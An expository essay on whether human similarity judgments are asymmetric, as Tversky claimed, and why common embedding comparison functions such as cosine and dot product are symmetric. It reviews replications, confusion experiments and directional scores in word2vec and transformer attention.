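# Asymmetric Human Similarity Judgments and Symmetric Distances in Learned Embeddings

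## Similarity, distance and what makes an embedding symmetric

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argues that people's similarity judgments depend on the order of comparison. Of 69 students asked to choose between two phrases, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Similarity ratings were also higher when North Korea was compared to China than when China was compared to North Korea. An embedding represents each country as a list of numbers, and the usual measures of how close two lists are give the same result in either order. This difference between human judgments and embeddings might come from how people picture the countries, from the wording of the question, or simply from the formula chosen to compare the lists.

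A similarity judgment is any response from which a researcher can infer how alike a person finds two things. A rating on a scale is the most direct kind, but sorting items into groups and mistaking one item for another also count. The question "how similar are a and b?" gives both items the same role. A directional comparison, such as "how similar is a to b?" or "a is similar to b", gives them different roles, with a as the subject and b as the referent.

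Tversky observed that people tend to use the more prominent item, the one that is more salient, familiar or typical, as the referent. They say that the son resembles the father and that an ellipse is like a circle. Swapping the items can also change what the comparison is about. "A man is like a tree" suggests that man has roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that the tree has a life history. So a person who answers differently when the order is reversed may not be contradicting themselves, because the two questions may be about different facts.

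### The metric axioms

Before Tversky, most theories of similarity represented items as points in a space and treated dissimilarity as the distance between them. A distance d is a metric if it meets three conditions for all items a, b and c:

- **Minimality:** d(a, a) = 0, and no distance is smaller than that. Mathematicians usually add that only identical points lie at distance zero.
- **Symmetry:** d(a, b) = d(b, a).
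- **The triangle inequality:** d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c), so that a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

The North Korea example is a problem for symmetry, which is the easiest of the three conditions to test because the test needs very little theory. If people reliably rate a as more similar to b than b is to a, then no symmetric distance can reproduce their ratings, whatever formula turns distance into a rating. Squaring a symmetric score, taking its logarithm or adding a constant to it produces another symmetric score. Tversky called the symmetry assumption "apparently false", but also wrote that it seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. How far a symmetric model goes wrong therefore depends on how large and how common the asymmetries are, which a single pair of countries cannot show.

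Another objection to modelling similarity as distance is that human judgments violate the triangle inequality, but this is harder to establish. In Tversky's example, adapted from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba (they are neighbours) and Cuba is similar to Russia (they were political allies), yet Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Ratings alone cannot refute the inequality, because adding a large enough constant to every distance between different items will always satisfy it, as Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013) point out in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric*.

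### Embeddings and the usual ways to compare them

An embedding is a learned list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, an image or some other item. Two numbers can specify a point on a plane and three can specify a point in a room, so researchers call an embedding a point in a space, even when it has hundreds of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea of representing words as points to work in the 1950s by Charles Osgood and colleagues, who described each word by three ratings: how pleasant it is, how intense an emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. In this scheme, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6).

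Modern systems learn the numbers instead of collecting them from people. The word2vec program, for example, starts with random vectors. As it processes a large body of text, it shifts each word's vector towards those of the words that occur near it and away from those of words drawn at random. The resulting vectors have between 50 and 1,000 entries. No entry has a clear meaning of its own, but words with related meanings end up with vectors near one another. The neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy" and "juice".

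Psychologists had been making such spaces from people's similarity judgments. In multidimensional scaling, the researcher looks for an arrangement of points in which items judged similar lie close together. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as a standard tool of cognitive science. If human similarity is asymmetric, that is awkward for these maps as well as for machine learning.

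A comparison function is the rule that turns two embeddings into a score. Three are in common use, and Google's machine-learning course sets them side by side:

- The **dot product** multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … It grows when the vectors point the same way and also when they are long.
- **Cosine** is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, a·b / (|a||b|). Only the angle between the vectors matters. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin call it by far the most common choice for words.
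- **Euclidean distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. It is the square root of (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …, and it falls as similarity rises.

In a made-up example, North Korea has the embedding n = (1, 2) and China has c = (4, 3). The dot product of n with c is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. The length of n is √5, or about 2.24, and the length of c is 5, so the cosine is 10 / (2.24 × 5), or about 0.89. The Euclidean distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. The table gives each score in both directions and for each item compared with itself.

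| Comparison function | n to c | c to n | n to n | c to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns agree in every row, and they would for any other pair of vectors, because multiplication gives the same product in either order and squaring removes the sign of a difference.

In this example c is the longer vector, and its length can plausibly be read as China's prominence. Jurafsky and Martin note that frequent words have longer vectors when the entries are counts of neighbouring words. Google's course makes the same point about popular videos and recommends the dot product to anyone who wants popularity to affect the score. The dot product can therefore make a prominent item more similar to everything. But the extra length raises China's score with North Korea by the same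 amount whether China is the subject or the referent, so it cannot make North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

The table also shows that a symmetric score need not come from a metric. The dot product of n with itself is 5, and its dot product with c is 10, so by this measure North Korea is more similar to China than to itself. Ram and Gray (2012), in *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures*, list this among the reasons methods for finding nearest neighbours do not carry over to the dot product. They also show that giving every vector the same length does not make the score a metric. With three vectors of length 1, they define distance as 1 minus the dot product (which for such vectors is 1 minus the cosine) and get distances of 0.226, 0.293 and 0.704. The first two add up to 0.519, which is less than the third, so the distances violate the triangle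 inequality. Scheirer and colleagues count cosine as meeting only one of the conditions for a metric, symmetry.

The triangle inequality is easy to restore by using Euclidean distance, which is a metric and, for vectors of length 1, equals √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This does not affect the North Korea problem, which concerns symmetry. Writers often confuse the triangle inequality with symmetry when they object that embeddings are "metric" and people are not. Cosine distance already violates the triangle inequality, but it is still symmetric, so it is no closer to reproducing the asymmetry of human judgments.

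### The points and the comparison function

An embedding is a set of points. Symmetry is a property of the function used to compare them, and the same points can also be compared with a directional score.

The same vectors n and c give asymmetric scores if we divide their dot product by the length of the subject only, instead of by both lengths as cosine does. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 10 / 2.24, or about 4.47, while that of China to North Korea is 10 / 5, or 2. Geometrically, the score is the length of the referent's projection onto the line through the subject, and a long vector has a longer projection onto a short one than the short one has onto it. The asymmetry also runs in Tversky's direction, with the less prominent country more similar to the more prominent one than the reverse. This shouldn't be taken as a theory of how people judge countries, because almost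 any formula that treats its two inputs differently will produce some asymmetry. Experiments are needed to test whether a formula produces the asymmetries that people show, in the right pairs and by the right amounts.

Cosine similarity, the customary measure, isn't necessarily the true similarity of the points either. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that for some simple linear models the cosines between learned embeddings are not unique, and that for others they depend on the regularization used in training (a penalty that discourages large weights). Their proofs cover only linear models, but they argue that the same caution applies to deep networks. This is a reason not to infer from a symmetric cosine that what the network has learned about the two items is symmetric.

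Word2vec gives every word two vectors, one for its role as the target word and one for its role as a neighbour of another target. It scores how likely "jam" is to appear near "apricot" by taking the dot product of apricot's target vector with jam's neighbour vector. Scoring "apricot" as a neighbour of "jam" uses the other two vectors. The dot product is symmetric, but the two scores can differ because each word has a separate vector for each role. In practice, people usually discard the neighbour vectors, or add each word's two vectors together, and then compute cosines, which removes any directional difference. It is less clear how much information this loses. With a window that extends equally far on both sides, "apricot" occurs near "jam" exactly as often as "jam" occurs near "apricot", so the text provides little basis for learning a difference.

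Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, use a directional score at every layer. Their attention mechanism computes how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on each other token. It multiplies the two tokens' embeddings by different learned matrices, then takes the dot product of the results. This is equivalent to a bilinear similarity, x^T W y, where W need not be symmetric. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) illustrates the need for direction with "the bank approved the loan" and "the loan approved the bank". A symmetric record of which words occur together is the same for both sentences.

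How directional the matrices become depends on how the model is trained. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured them in many trained models, including members of the BERT, GPT, LLaMA and Mistral families. The matrices were more directional in models trained to predict the next token, and more symmetric in models trained to fill in a missing token from the text on both sides. Their explanation is that in next-token training a token helps to predict only what comes after it, whereas in fill-in training any two tokens can help to predict each other. Attention scores show that comparisons between vectors are not inherently symmetric, although a score measures how useful one token is for processing another, which is not what people report when they rate countries.

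### Why compare a model's similarities with people's

Representational alignment is how closely a model's similarity scores match people's similarity judgments. To measure it, researchers typically collect human judgments for all pairs in a set of items, compute the model's scores for the same pairs, and correlate the two lists. If each list has only one number per unordered pair, the comparison leaves out any asymmetry in the human judgments, so a model could match people perfectly on this measure without capturing any of that asymmetry.

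Such comparisons are of interest partly because of value learning, inferring what people value from their judgments, choices or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. People can show only a small part of what they value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference that few people have had occasion to demonstrate. A system has to predict the rest, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem.

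Similarity between acts is one way to predict which ones a person would object to. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that is penalised for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to avoid similar acts too, including worse ones it has not yet tried, which works only if the robot groups acts roughly as the owner does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about concepts. An observer who does not realise that a pedestrian is unaware of the bike lane may conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

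If human similarity judgments are asymmetric, a lesson about stealing candy might carry over to robbery more or less readily than a lesson about robbery carries over to stealing candy. A symmetric score cannot represent that difference. This is only a possibility so far, and it assumes that values spread from case to case by similarity. De Font-Reaulx thinks that values often spread in other ways. For example, someone who knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu, and that she believes a vaccine will help, can infer that she values being vaccinated without asking whether vaccination resembles anything else she likes.

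## Rating experiments that reverse the order of comparison

Tversky used countries and geometric figures to test whether similarity ratings change when the order of comparison is reversed, and found small but statistically significant differences. Other researchers have since had trouble reproducing these differences, even in a replication with more than 3,500 participants.

### Countries and figures

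Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati put together 21 pairs of countries in which they expected one country to be more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg. They asked 69 Israeli students which country in each pair was more prominent, and in every pair but one, more than two-thirds picked the expected country. Another 69 students then chose between the sentences "country a is similar to country b" and "country b is similar to country a". In all 21 pairs, most students preferred the sentence with the more prominent country as the referent. The 66-to-3 vote on North Korea and China was typical.

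Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20, with the countries in each pair in opposite orders. For example, one group rated how similar Poland is to the USSR, and the other rated how similar the USSR is to Poland. Each list had the more prominent country first in about half of the pairs, so a group that gave high ratings to every pair would not create an asymmetry.

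Average similarity ratings were higher when the more prominent country was the referent. Tversky first tested this difference by treating each pair of countries as one observation, and got t(20) = 2.92. A difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if order had no effect. He then gave each participant an asymmetry score: the average rating for comparisons with a prominent referent, minus the average for comparisons with a prominent subject. The mean score was significantly above zero, t(153) = 2.99. *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati's fuller 1978 account of the experiments, gives the mean as 0.42 points.

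Two groups of 23 rated how different the countries were instead of how similar. If China is less similar to North Korea than North Korea is to China, then China should also be more different from North Korea than the reverse. The ratings did shift that way, by an average of 0.63 points (t(45) = 2.24). This makes it less likely that the asymmetry in similarity ratings arises simply because people give higher numbers to questions that sound natural. If "North Korea" sounds better as the subject in both kinds of question, that habit would raise similarity and difference ratings for the same order, but Tversky found that difference ratings were higher for the opposite order.

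The experiment with figures had the same design. In eight pairs, one figure had "better form" (roughly, it was more regular) than the other. In another eight, the figures were about equally regular but one was more complex. Tversky expected the better or more complex figure to be more prominent, and most participants did prefer to say that the less prominent figure was similar to the more prominent one. Two other groups, 132 people in all, rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, with the positions swapped between groups. The average asymmetry was 0.56 points, and it was significant for both sets of figures. The effect was therefore not limited to Israeli students' knowledge of geography.

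### Preferring a sentence and rating a pair

The choice of sentence and the ratings show an asymmetry in the same direction, but it is much stronger in the choice of sentence. Averaged over the 21 pairs, 92% of participants preferred the sentence with the prominent country as the referent, while the ratings differed between the two orders by less than half a point on a 20-point scale. The table gives seven of the pairs from Tversky and Gati's data, with the ratings to about the nearest tenth.

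| Pair (more prominent country first) | Preferred the prominent country as referent | Rating with prominent country as subject | Rating with prominent country as referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, North Korea | 96% | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| United States, Mexico | 91% | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Belgium, Luxembourg | 96% | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| United States, USSR | 66% | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| England, Ireland | 97% | 13.3 | 13.4 |
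| West Germany, Austria | 87% | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| Japan, Philippines | 94% | 12.4 | 11.9 |

*Asymmetries of comparison* (Aguilar and Medin, 1999) reports that reversing the order of comparison shifted ratings in the predicted direction for 15 of 21 pairs. North Korea and China, an often-quoted example, is one of the pairs with a large shift. The ratings for Ireland and England hardly changed, although almost everyone preferred to say that Ireland is similar to England. For Japan and the Philippines, the ratings shifted against the prediction, despite a 94% preference for one order.

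The two measures can disagree because a forced choice between two sentences records only which one a person prefers, not how strongly. If every participant had the same very slight preference, the vote would be unanimous. The choice may also reflect style rather than similarity. Someone can follow the custom of saying that a son resembles his father while believing that the father resembles the son just as much. The 66-to-3 vote is therefore good evidence that people care about the order of a similarity statement, but poor evidence about the size of any asymmetry in the similarity itself.

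### Distances from a reference point

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch got a similar result without rating scales in experiments published in 1975, which used colours, line orientations and numbers. The prototypes, or natural reference points, were pure colours, lines at standard orientations such as the vertical, and multiples of 10. The other items were variants, such as an off-red, a line at some other angle, or the number 103.

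In one wording task, participants filled in sentence frames such as "___ is virtually ___". They generally put the prototype second, preferring "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". This task is similar to Tversky's sentence-choice task and has the same limitation.

In the other task, Rosch fixed one stimulus at the centre of a semicircular board and asked participants to place a second so that the gap between them represented how far apart they felt. In all three domains, participants left a smaller gap when they placed a variant relative to a fixed prototype than when they placed the prototype relative to a fixed variant. For example, they put 103 closer to a fixed 100 than they put 100 to a fixed 103. This finding is awkward for accounts that treat similarity as distance, because the physical distances participants chose depended on which stimulus was fixed.

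Tversky counted this as support for his account, assuming that the fixed stimulus acts as the referent and the one in the participant's hand as the subject. Rosch attributed the asymmetry to the special role of prototypes in thinking, whereas Tversky attributed it to relative prominence. His explanation would also predict asymmetries between two variants when one is a little more prominent than the other. Tversky pointed out that the two explanations practically coincide if being prototypical is a matter of degree.

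On Rosch's board, one item stays fixed and the participant moves the other towards it, which makes the direction of comparison much harder to ignore than in a printed question. This may be why the result was consistent across such different materials. It also means that failures to replicate the rating experiments don't automatically count against her experiment.

### Replications with one order per participant

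Aguilar and Medin tested whether Tversky's asymmetries depended on using a list containing only countries, which might encourage people to judge every pair on the same few features, such as size and location. Their first experiment used 12 pairs of countries, including five of Tversky's, and 12 pairs of animals. A separate group had largely agreed on which country in each pair was larger or more populous and which animal was bigger or more ferocious. In the main experiment, 84 students answered questions of the form "How similar is X to Y?" on a scale from 1 to 9. Some students saw only countries and animals, in separate blocks, and others saw the same pairs mixed with drinks, tools, toys and so on.

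There was no asymmetry in either condition. For countries in the unmixed lists, the average rating was 5.48 with the prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject. In the mixed lists the averages were 5.48 and 5.52, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. For animals in the unmixed lists, both averages were 4.88. Aguilar and Medin then tried a version they thought was stronger, in which the question named the feature to consider ("How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"). The ratings were again almost identical in the two orders.

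Their second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as zebra and skunk or brain and computer, and 261 students, each of whom rated either similarity or difference. Some also listed the features that came to mind. Among those who rated similarity without listing features, the average was 4.60 with the more prominent item as the subject and 4.54 with it as the referent, a small difference in the opposite direction from the prediction. Together, three measures of prominence explained only 3 or 4% of the variation between pairs in how the similarity ratings shifted when the order was reversed.

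Reversing the order could change the rating of an individual pair a lot, but not in a repeatable way. Participants who only gave ratings judged a brain to be more similar to a computer (6.76) than a computer is to a brain (5.52). Most people had picked "brain" as the more prominent item, so this difference of more than a point was opposite to the predicted direction. Among participants who also listed features, the same pair shifted by about a quarter of a point in the predicted direction. A single striking pair, including North Korea and China, is therefore weak evidence.

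The order of the words did not change participants' ratings, but their feature lists suggest that they noticed the order and that it changed what they thought about. In the similarity task, people listed more features that belonged only to the subject of the comparison than features that belonged only to the referent, an average of 57 against 51 per pair. This held in 23 of 29 pairs.

A better defence of Tversky is that prominence was less clear-cut in this experiment. On average, 70% of participants agreed about which item was more prominent, and only 61% preferred the sentence with that item as the referent. For some pairs, the two measures conflicted. For example, 86% thought a kangaroo was more prominent than a rabbit, but 65% would rather say that a kangaroo is similar to a rabbit than the reverse. It isn't obvious which direction the theory predicts for such pairs. But this defence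 doesn't apply to the first experiment, in which people agreed strongly about the sizes of the countries and animals, or to another replication that Aguilar and Medin ran. Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal had reported in 1996 that people rate an unfamiliar country as slightly more similar to a familiar one than the reverse. Using the same countries and procedure, Aguilar and Medin found a difference in the same direction, but it was less than a tenth of a point. It was not significant, even after they doubled the number of participants by adding the results of a second version. They wrote that they had no idea why an exact replication had failed.

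These samples were small for such a subtle effect, and an experiment with 84 people could easily miss an asymmetry of the size Tversky reported. The largest test did not have this problem. It was part of Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories in many countries ran the same 28 psychology experiments. To replicate Tversky and Gati's work, 3,549 participants rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with each person seeing one order of each pair, as in the original. The average rating was 9.42 with the less prominent country first and 9.43 with the more prominent country first. Another 3,582 participants rated differences, and their ratings showed no reliable asymmetry either. FORRT's *Studies of Similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this replication of Tversky and Gati's work and marks it as failed. The atlas does not count Aguilar and Medin's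 experiments, which mostly used different pairs.

The sample was large enough for the null result to be evidence against an effect of the original size. The average asymmetry score was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04. Tversky's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If people's scores varied by a similar amount in the replication, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07 points on the 20-point scale, far below the original 0.42. Of the 49 samples, none had a significant effect in Tversky's direction and one had a significant effect in the opposite direction. If the effect were present everywhere at its original size, around half of the samples should have shown it.

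The asymmetry might occur only in some populations. Students in Jerusalem in the 1970s presumably knew more about Albania or Syria than many participants in a modern multi-country study do, and Aguilar and Medin changed some of Tversky's pairs partly because their pilot work suggested that American students knew less geography. If someone knows little about either country in a pair, neither is likely to be prominent enough to create an asymmetry. Many Labs 2 found little sign overall that its results depended on where the participants were, but Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, question whether its comparisons between cultures could support that conclusion. Even if the asymmetry does occur in some populations, Tversky proposed it as a general feature of directional comparison, and that general claim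 has not held up for ratings.

### Rating both orders in succession

Aguilar and Medin finally found an asymmetry in their third experiment. They took the 12 pairs from the second experiment on which people agreed most about which item was more prominent, and asked each participant to rate both orders, one immediately after the other. The average similarity rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject (t(11) = 2.30). Nine of the 12 pairs shifted in the predicted direction. Ratings of difference also shifted, from 5.66 to 5.84.

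Researchers can detect smaller effects when the same people provide the ratings for both conditions. Some people use the top of a scale freely and others never go above 6, but these habits cancel out when researchers compare a person's two ratings of the same pair. Seeing the two questions together also makes the difference between them clear, so participants are less likely to treat "How similar is a skunk to a zebra?" as a question about skunks and zebras in general.

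The drawback is that participants can work out what the experiment is about. Someone who has just rated how similar a skunk is to a zebra, and is then asked how similar a zebra is to a skunk, may reasonably conclude that the researcher expects a different answer. Psychologists call this kind of influence a demand effect. Participants wouldn't know from this alone which rating should be higher, but they could go by the wording and give the lower rating to the question that sounds odd. Their strong preference for one sentence over the other would then produce a difference in ratings that they would not otherwise have made. Aguilar and Medin's result doesn't show whether this happened. It also doesn't show that the change of design was responsible, because they had also switched to pairs with clearer differences in prominence.

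An experiment by Ortony, Vondruska and colleagues (1985), in *Salience, Similes, and the Asymmetry of Similarity*, gives some idea of how much a procedure can add to the measured asymmetry. They showed 62 students both orders of a comparison side by side and asked them to tick the more sensible one. The students then rated how similar the two things were on a 6-point scale, first in the order they had ticked and then in the other. Ratings fell by 0.72 points for literal comparisons and by 1.61 for similes such as "a smile is like a magnet". As a share of the scale, even the smaller drop is more than six times Tversky's effect for countries.

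However, the ratings also fell by 0.64 points for nonsensical comparisons, which Ortony and colleagues had made by pairing terms at random. There is no good reason to expect a random pair to have a real direction of similarity. More likely, people who had just called one order less sensible then rated it lower to be consistent. The measure also compares each participant's preferred order with the rejected one, so arbitrary individual preferences add up, whereas they would cancel out if the researchers had fixed the expected direction in advance. The procedure could therefore account for most of the 0.72-point drop for literal comparisons but, by the same reasoning, not for most of the 1.61-point drop for similes. The larger drop also fits the common observation that many similes stop working when reversed.

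Ortony and colleagues showed both orders together because, in pilot studies, people who read a reversed simile such as "a magnet is like a smile" tended to switch it back in their heads and judge the usual version. If people do the same with countries, experiments that show each person only one order would underestimate the asymmetry. This is the best argument for trusting the side-by-side results over the null ones. It is less convincing for ordinary comparisons, though, because people can understand "China is similar to North Korea" without reversing it.

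### How large the effect is

The next table lists the main results. A positive number is a shift in the direction Tversky predicted. The last column divides each shift by the distance between the ends of the rating scale, so that the results can be compared.

| Experiment | Orders each participant rated | Scale | Shift in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, similarity of countries | One | 1–20 | 0.42 | 2.2% |
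| Tversky and Gati, difference of countries | One | 1–20 | 0.63 | 3.3% |
| Tversky and Gati, figures | One | 1–20 | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries in unmixed lists | One | 1–9 | 0.09 | 1.1% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 30 varied pairs, ratings only | One | 1–9 | −0.06 | −0.8% |
| Many Labs 2, similarity of countries | One | 1–20 | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 12 selected pairs | Both, in succession | 1–9 | 0.25 | 3.1% |

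The best estimate of the asymmetry in an ordinary rating task, in which each person sees a pair once, is now close to zero. Many Labs 2 had more than 20 times as many participants as Tversky's experiment with countries, so any average weighted by sample size is well below a tenth of a point on the 20-point scale. When researchers have found an asymmetry in literal comparisons between clearly unequal items, it has been around 2 or 3% of the scale. Ortony and colleagues found much larger asymmetries in side-by-side ratings, but those ratings measure something different, for the reasons given above.

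Asymmetry seems more likely when people agree that one item is much more prominent than the other and the task makes them notice the direction of the comparison. Rosch's board drew attention to direction, as did rating both orders in succession. Neither condition guarantees an effect. Aguilar and Medin found no reliable asymmetry in comparisons of familiar with unfamiliar countries, even though the difference in prominence should have been clear enough.

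Asymmetry can appear for some kinds of pairs and not others. In *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*, listeners rated how different two sounds were, with each pair played in both orders. The ratings were symmetric when both sounds were recordings of instruments and when both were artificially transformed. In one set of sounds, listeners rated mixed pairs as more different when the transformed sound came first. This fits Tversky's account if listeners treated the first sound as the referent and compared the second with it, but not if they did the reverse. When no sentence marks the subject and the referent, researchers can easily assign those roles after seeing the data.

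Other order effects arise because reversing a comparison changes what it is about, as with the man and the tree. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports such cases in comparisons between word pairs, where order affects which relation people notice in the second pair. These effects are real but depend on the particular items, and there is no reason for them to always favour the prominent item as the referent.

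Newer work still accepts the original finding. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), a mathematical framework for comparing documents, cites Tversky's asymmetry as a direct violation of the symmetry axiom. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) ran the country experiment on language models and found that order changed their ratings too, though not always significantly. Such work extends or builds on Tversky's result without making the human ratings any more reliable.

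Tversky conceded that symmetry is often a useful approximation, and he and Gati called the effects "relatively small". They compared a symmetric map of similarities to a surveyor's use of flat geometry, which gives excellent results over short distances but doesn't show that the earth is flat.

A symmetric model can approximate their ratings closely. With the prominent country as the subject, average ratings ranged from 3.4 for the USSR and Israel to 17.0 for the United States and Canada. A model that predicted the midpoint between the average ratings for the two orders would be off by about 0.2 points for a pair with the average asymmetry, and by about 0.5 for North Korea and China. An embedding that ranked the 21 pairs correctly would capture nearly everything in these ratings, whichever order the participants saw.

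## Confusions, choices, associations and inferences

Ratings depend on how participants understand the word "similar" and how they use the scale. Researchers can avoid both problems by inferring similarity from which items people mistake for each other, which item they think of when they see another, and how readily they assume that a fact about one item also holds for another. Mistakes show a clearer asymmetry than ratings do. But people also guess, forget and choose between alternatives in these tasks, which can make their responses asymmetric even if the underlying similarity is symmetric.

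### Mistaking one item for another

Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested 32 participants with eight block letters, some of which contained others. An E, for example, is an F with an extra line along the bottom. On each trial, two letters flashed side by side on a noisy screen for about a millisecond each, the right one 630 milliseconds after the left. Participants pressed one key if the letters were identical and another if they were not. One letter, the standard, stayed the same for a block of ten trials, and participants knew it in advance. In each block, it appeared three times with itself and once with each of the other seven letters.

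Tversky assumed that people compare the changing letter (the subject) with the standard (the referent), and that a letter is more prominent than any letter it contains. His theory then predicts that people will mistake an F for a standard E more often than they mistake an E for a standard F. For the 19 pairs in which one letter contained the other, participants wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the changing letter, and on 12.4% when the changing letter contained the standard. The difference was highly significant, t(31) = 4.41.

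Tversky found a similar pattern in two older sets of data. In a 1957 study by Ernst Rothkopf, 598 people judged whether pairs of Morse code signals were the same. Each person judged about a quarter of all the possible pairs of 36 signals, counting both orders. In 1967, Wish did the same with 32 artificial signals, each made of three tones separated by two silences, with every tone and silence either short or long. Tversky treated the longer signal in a pair as the more prominent one and counted how often each order produced more "same" responses.

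| Pairs of signals | More "same" responses with the shorter signal first | More with the longer signal first | Tied | Average difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code, all 555 pairs of unequal length | 336 | 181 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Morse code, 195 pairs in which the longer signal contains the shorter | 128 | 55 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Wish's tones, 386 pairs of unequal length | 241 | 117 | 28 | 5.9 |

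Excluding ties, about two-thirds of the pairs went in the same direction in both studies. Tversky's significance tests probably overstate the certainty because they treat the pairs as independent. Each signal appears in many pairs, so a few unusual signals could affect much of the table. Even so, it would be surprising if chance had produced such similar results with two different sets of signals.

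It is less clear that prominence explains the pattern. The signals came one after the other, and no standard or sentence marked either one as the subject. Tversky acknowledged this and inferred from the results that the first signal must be the subject. If the counts had come out the other way, he could have inferred that the first signal was the referent, which is the assumption his theory needs to fit the musical timbre experiment.

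Memory is another possible cause. Listeners have to remember the first signal while the second one plays, and a long signal may be harder to remember than a short one. This could make responses depend on the order of the signals even if their similarity were symmetric. The letter experiment is better protected against this problem because the standard was always on the left, and so came first, for half of the participants and always on the right for the other half.

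### Response bias

In another common kind of confusion experiment, participants see one item at a time and try to identify it. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, cites several studies of letters and digits in which the errors were asymmetric. Psychologists usually attribute such asymmetries to response bias, participants' tendency to favour some answers regardless of what they perceive.

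In a made-up example, participants see either an E or an F, and fail to make out each letter on 20% of trials. When they fail, they guess E 70% of the time and F 30% of the time. They therefore call an F an "E" on 14% of F trials, but call an E an "F" on only 6% of E trials. The errors are asymmetric even though participants perceive the two letters equally well.

Cohen and Tversky ruled out a bias toward answering "E" by using the same-different task, in which participants never named a letter. A general preference for the "same" key could not explain the asymmetry either, because it would raise errors in both directions.

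However, a preference for answering "same" that changed from block to block could still explain the asymmetry. Participants may have been readier to answer "same" when the standard was a complex letter such as E. One could check whether they also answered "same" more often in those blocks when the two letters were identical.

The noise on the screen could also explain these errors. Someone who expects an E and sees an F may reasonably suspect that the noise hid the missing line. Someone who expects an F and sees an E has less reason for doubt, because noise is unlikely to add a whole line. So even a person who considers the letters equally similar in both directions could reasonably answer "same" more often in the first case. Tversky's explanation, that people give more weight to the features of the subject than to those of the referent, predicts the same errors, but it should also apply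 when people can see the letters clearly.

Corter's own experiments show that identifying an item can involve a process that comparing two items does not. They tested a proposal by the psychologist Carol Krumhansl that crowding, or having many similar items nearby, makes two items seem less alike. Krumhansl had found that Morse signals with very asymmetric confusions also tended to differ in crowding, which made it a rival to Tversky's explanation based on length. These explanations are hard to separate in existing data. In one set of digits, for instance, crowding correlated at 0.77 with the number of features that two digits shared.

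Corter therefore varied crowding directly. Two groups saw sets of the same size, but the extra items clustered around a different target in each set. In the first experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses, and adding near-copies of one ellipse did not make it seem less similar to the others. Crowding also had no effect in two more rating experiments and two same-different experiments. It did affect responses when Corter changed one of the same-different experiments to an identification task. Corter concluded that crowding affects how people choose a response but is not an important influence on similarity itself. An asymmetry in identification errors may likewise come from how people choose a response.

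Some researchers describe asymmetric confusions with an item bias, a term for a single item that raises or lowers every similarity in which that item plays a given role. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, found that adding such terms to a symmetric model reduced its error on the Morse data by about two-thirds. Item biases describe the asymmetry compactly, but they do not show whether the bias comes from perception, memory or the choice of response.

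### Producing or choosing a match

In a production task, participants get one item and respond with another. In word association, for example, "leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than "tiger" makes them think of "leopard". Wendell Garner found a similar asymmetry when he showed people a pattern of dots and asked them to pick a similar but not identical one from a given set. They usually chose "good" patterns as matches for "bad" ones, but not the reverse.

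The usual explanation is that some words come to mind more easily than others whatever the prompt, and "tiger" is a more common word than "leopard". Tversky accepted that this matters, but proposed that similarity also contributes. On his account, a participant given "leopard" is in effect answering the question "What is a leopard like?", so the leopard is the subject and the answer is the referent. If a leopard is more similar to a tiger than a tiger is to a leopard, people will answer "tiger" to "leopard" more often than "leopard" to "tiger".

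Garner's task is better evidence for Tversky than word association, because its participants had the possible answers in front of them and did not have to retrieve anything from memory. Tversky himself wrote that availability is probably less applicable when people select from a specified set.

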